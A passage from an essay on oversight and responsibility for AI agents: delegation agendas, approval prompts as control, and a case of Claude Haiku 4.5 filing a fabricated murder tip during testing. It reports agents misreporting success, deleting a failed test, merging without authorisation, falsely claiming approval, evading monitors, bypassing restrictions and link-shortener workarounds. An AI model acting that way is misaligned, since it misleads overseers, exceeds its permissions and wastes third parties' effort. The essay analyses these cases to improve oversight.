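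The number of agents per person also matters. Waymo's remote assistants each cover many cars, but they only have to respond when a car requests help. Someone supervising many agents often has to rely on the agents' own reports of what they did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. At that rate, someone who oversees 50 sessions a day would receive about one seriously misleading report a day, and it might look no different from the rest.

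### Whose reasons an agent should track

Baum and colleagues begin with a dilemma about the secretary agent. If the group leader approves every action, she gives up most of the benefit of having an agent. At 40 items an hour, reviewing each for 90 seconds would take the whole hour. If she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, the harm may already be done.

Many of these harms don't appear in any single action. Suppose the agent declines one meeting because the slot is taken, another because it doesn't recognise the sender, and a third because the topic is minor. Each decision is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary, so most of the week's refusals go to students. The group leader cares about supervising them and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it. On the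 proximity scale, the agent tracked her proximal reasons but failed to track a distal one.

Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to make her distal reasons explicit before the agent starts. They call the result a normative agenda, meaning a documented statement of the conditions under which she delegates the work. It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the secretary agent:

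| Content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep routine mail moving, but give supervision priority over publicity |
| Limits of authority | Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Students depend on these meetings more than other people do |
| Triggers for asking a human | The agent has declined the same student twice |

The agenda resembles the directive that Devitt proposes for military commanders, but the group leader is supposed to revise it after each period of work, when she inspects what the agent did. Inspection may also reveal priorities she never wrote down. For example, she may discover how much it matters to her that students come first only when she sees the refusals. The triggers bring her back in while the agent is still working, so planning ahead supplements live supervision.

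For Baum and colleagues, the reasons in the agenda are those of the "principal", the person who delegates the task, and they come largely from her roles. As a supervisor she has duties to her students, and as a member of an institution she has to keep its confidential work private. They also use this to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that a reason that applies equally to everybody can't show who is responsible. Even if everyone has some reason to protect confidential work, that reason enters this agenda because of her position.

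The answer works for the secretary agent, but it supports tracking less than it seems to. Suppose a second professor at the same institute has the same duty of confidentiality. An agent that protects manuscripts responds to both professors' reasons equally well. The only thing that singles out one of them as the person who should answer for it is that she set it to work and could have revised its agenda. Those are facts about her place in the chain, which is what tracing examines. The example therefore fits Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, in which tracing alone determines who is responsible.

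The proposal also gives outsiders' reasons less weight than they had in the zebra crossing example, where the pedestrian's own reasons came first. Under the proposal, a student's interests count because her supervisor has duties to her, although the student may challenge the agenda later if she has the standing and resources. Someone to whom the principal owes no particular duty, or whom the principal forgets, depends on general norms that may not be in the agenda at all.

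Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. It must be able to represent reasons together with their exceptions, not just a closed list of rules. It must keep records that the principal can read and compare with the agenda. The principal's revisions must also take effect promptly, without retraining the model each time. Baum and colleagues say that if current agents can't meet these requirements, people should postpone the high-risk uses rather than relax the requirements.

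The evidence they cite is discouraging. Shapira and colleagues found eleven kinds of failure in a live test of agents, including obeying people who were not their owners and reporting tasks as complete when they were not. Kilov and colleagues found that language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when these were mixed with a lot of other detail, as they would be in an inbox.

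### Answering for an agent's mistakes

If the secretary agent sends a manuscript to the wrong person, Baum and colleagues think the group leader has to explain and justify her agenda, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, which may follow once she has given her reasons.

Their argument has three premises:

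1. A person's role can oblige her to guard against the harms her activities may cause, as a driver must guard against collisions.
2. The agenda sets out what her roles require of her.
3. When the activity is running an agent, guarding against these harms consists in writing, monitoring and revising the agenda.

Someone who does this work is therefore already meeting her obligation, unless she does it only as a formality or runs an agent she can't oversee.

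The third premise is doubtful because guarding against harm includes limiting it once it has begun, which can require contacting people who never appear in the agenda. If the agent has already sent the manuscript, for example, the group leader ought to tell the author what happened and ask the recipient to delete it, and improving next week's agenda would do neither.

Jarmak's rule, by contrast, is to assign responsibility only where control exists. The group leader had no control over the particular message, but she did control the instructions and permissions, and could have prohibited sending manuscripts. Under either view, she can reasonably answer for not doing so. The two views would differ if she had prohibited it, the agent had ignored the prohibition and only the developer could have made it obey. Under Jarmak's rule, attention would then turn to the developer. Under strict answerability,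 the group leader would still have to explain why she used an agent that didn't follow her instructions. That is fair if she had reason to suspect it wouldn't follow them, and much less fair if the seller had assured her that it would.

The rule, like Flemisch and colleagues' comparison, is satisfied even when nobody has any control or responsibility. An organisation should therefore make sure that somebody can control the agent before deciding who answers for it.

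### Whether approval prompts amount to control

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. Jarmak distinguishes two kinds of approval that can look identical on the screen. In an *advisory review*, the system can record a refusal and still carry out the action. An *effective gate* connects the decision to the point where the system executes the action, so refusing or amending the action changes what can happen next. A company can test which one it has by refusing a harmless action and checking whether it happens anyway.

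A reviewer also needs evidence. Jarmak notes that reviewers can seem ineffective because the screen hid the information they needed, and asks whether a reviewer looking at a short summary of code changes has seen the riskiest decisions. An agent's own report is not enough. In a set of 1,750 runs with four models, one model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44 percent of its tasks, so a reviewer who approved everything it submitted would have accepted a failure more than half the time. Jarmak therefore accepts an agent's report only as a sign that work is ready to check, and requires independent evidence before anyone treats the work as complete.

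Agents sometimes bypass the reviewer. Some of the coding agents in Zhang's sessions merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that another AI system had approved their work. Severe evasion of monitoring occurred in about 2 percent of sessions. A permission setting that blocked merging would have prevented the unauthorised merges, but a prompt that the agents could skip would not have.

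Counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure how much control a user has over an agent. A user who approves 98 of 100 actions may have read them all carefully and found two bad ones, or she may have clicked by reflex and refused two at random. A user who never interrupts may have a reliable agent or may not be watching it. Verhagen and colleagues' hit rate, the share of necessary interventions that a person makes, would distinguish these cases. A company could measure it by planting a few bad actions among the real ones.

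An approval prompt gives a person control over one action if saying no blocks it, they can see what is at stake, and they have time to think. Few people could review every step of a long task this way. It is more realistic for a small number of actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or contacting a public authority. Even a prompt that met all three conditions would not have helped the group leader's students, since she would probably have approved each refusal.

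### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model made up an eyewitness account during this automated testing.

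The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached the department.

Anthropic developed the model, deployed it and set the task, so one company fills several rows of the map. That makes it easier to see who might have acted.

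| Who | Could have prevented it | Could have noticed it | Could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who designed the test | By blocking forms on real websites, or using copies of them | By checking early runs | By stopping the test and telling the police |
| Staff who trained the model | By making such submissions less likely | By testing the model on sensitive forms | Only for the future |
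| Staff who reviewed transcripts | Only with a monitor that could block actions live | By covering this kind of run sooner | By telling the police sooner |
| People running the tip website | Perhaps, by screening out automated visitors | They or their filter marked the tip as spam | By keeping it from investigators |
| Police | No | Only by investigating the tip, which never reached them | By discarding it |

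The test designers had the best opportunity to prevent this. Anyone who tells a model to perform tasks on random webpages can expect some of them to have forms whose submissions real people read, even without foreseeing this particular website. A browser-enforced rule that the model could read any page but submit nothing would have been enough.

The model responded to its immediate task, since filling in a form is a natural example of what to do on that page. It did not respond to a more distal reason, shared by almost everyone, not to waste murder investigators' time. If nobody involved had recognised the danger and accepted the job of preventing it, there was a control gap from the moment the test began. It was hardly a responsibility gap, because the company could have restricted the test.

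The safeguard that worked was the outsiders' spam marking. It protected the investigation, but it gave the outsiders no control over the agent, and Anthropic did not learn from it that something had gone wrong.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) helps explain the delay. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, in which models are supposed to have no internet access. It later added runs with internet access, looking first for incidents as serious as those it had already reported and then for milder ones. Looking for the worst cases first is sensible, but people affected by a milder one wait longest, and a false lead in a murder case does more harm the longer somebody believes it.

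### What changed afterwards

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups its findings into four categories. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

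Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is the most dependable of the changes, because a model with no connection can't submit anything. But it applies only to internal evaluations, and customers' agents still need the web.

Anthropic also said its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and such tools can be narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so it is an effective gate in Jarmak's sense. But it might not catch a model that fills in a form on a page it was sent to, because the model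 has not escaped the test environment.

Changes to training are harder to assess. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, and said it was modifying training to make this less likely. The police tip seems to be a different problem. The form was open to anyone and the model had no evident restriction to get around, so training it to stop at restrictions may not prevent it from submitting a similar form. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, that Anthropic still considered its alignment training insufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

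Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that people there accepted responsibility, because the police had not known there was anything to ask about. But as Rijo points out, the company did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. A White House task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately. Such a duty could have shortened the delay between Anthropic finding the Philadelphia tip and telling the police, but not the earlier period when Anthropic did not know that its model had sent one.
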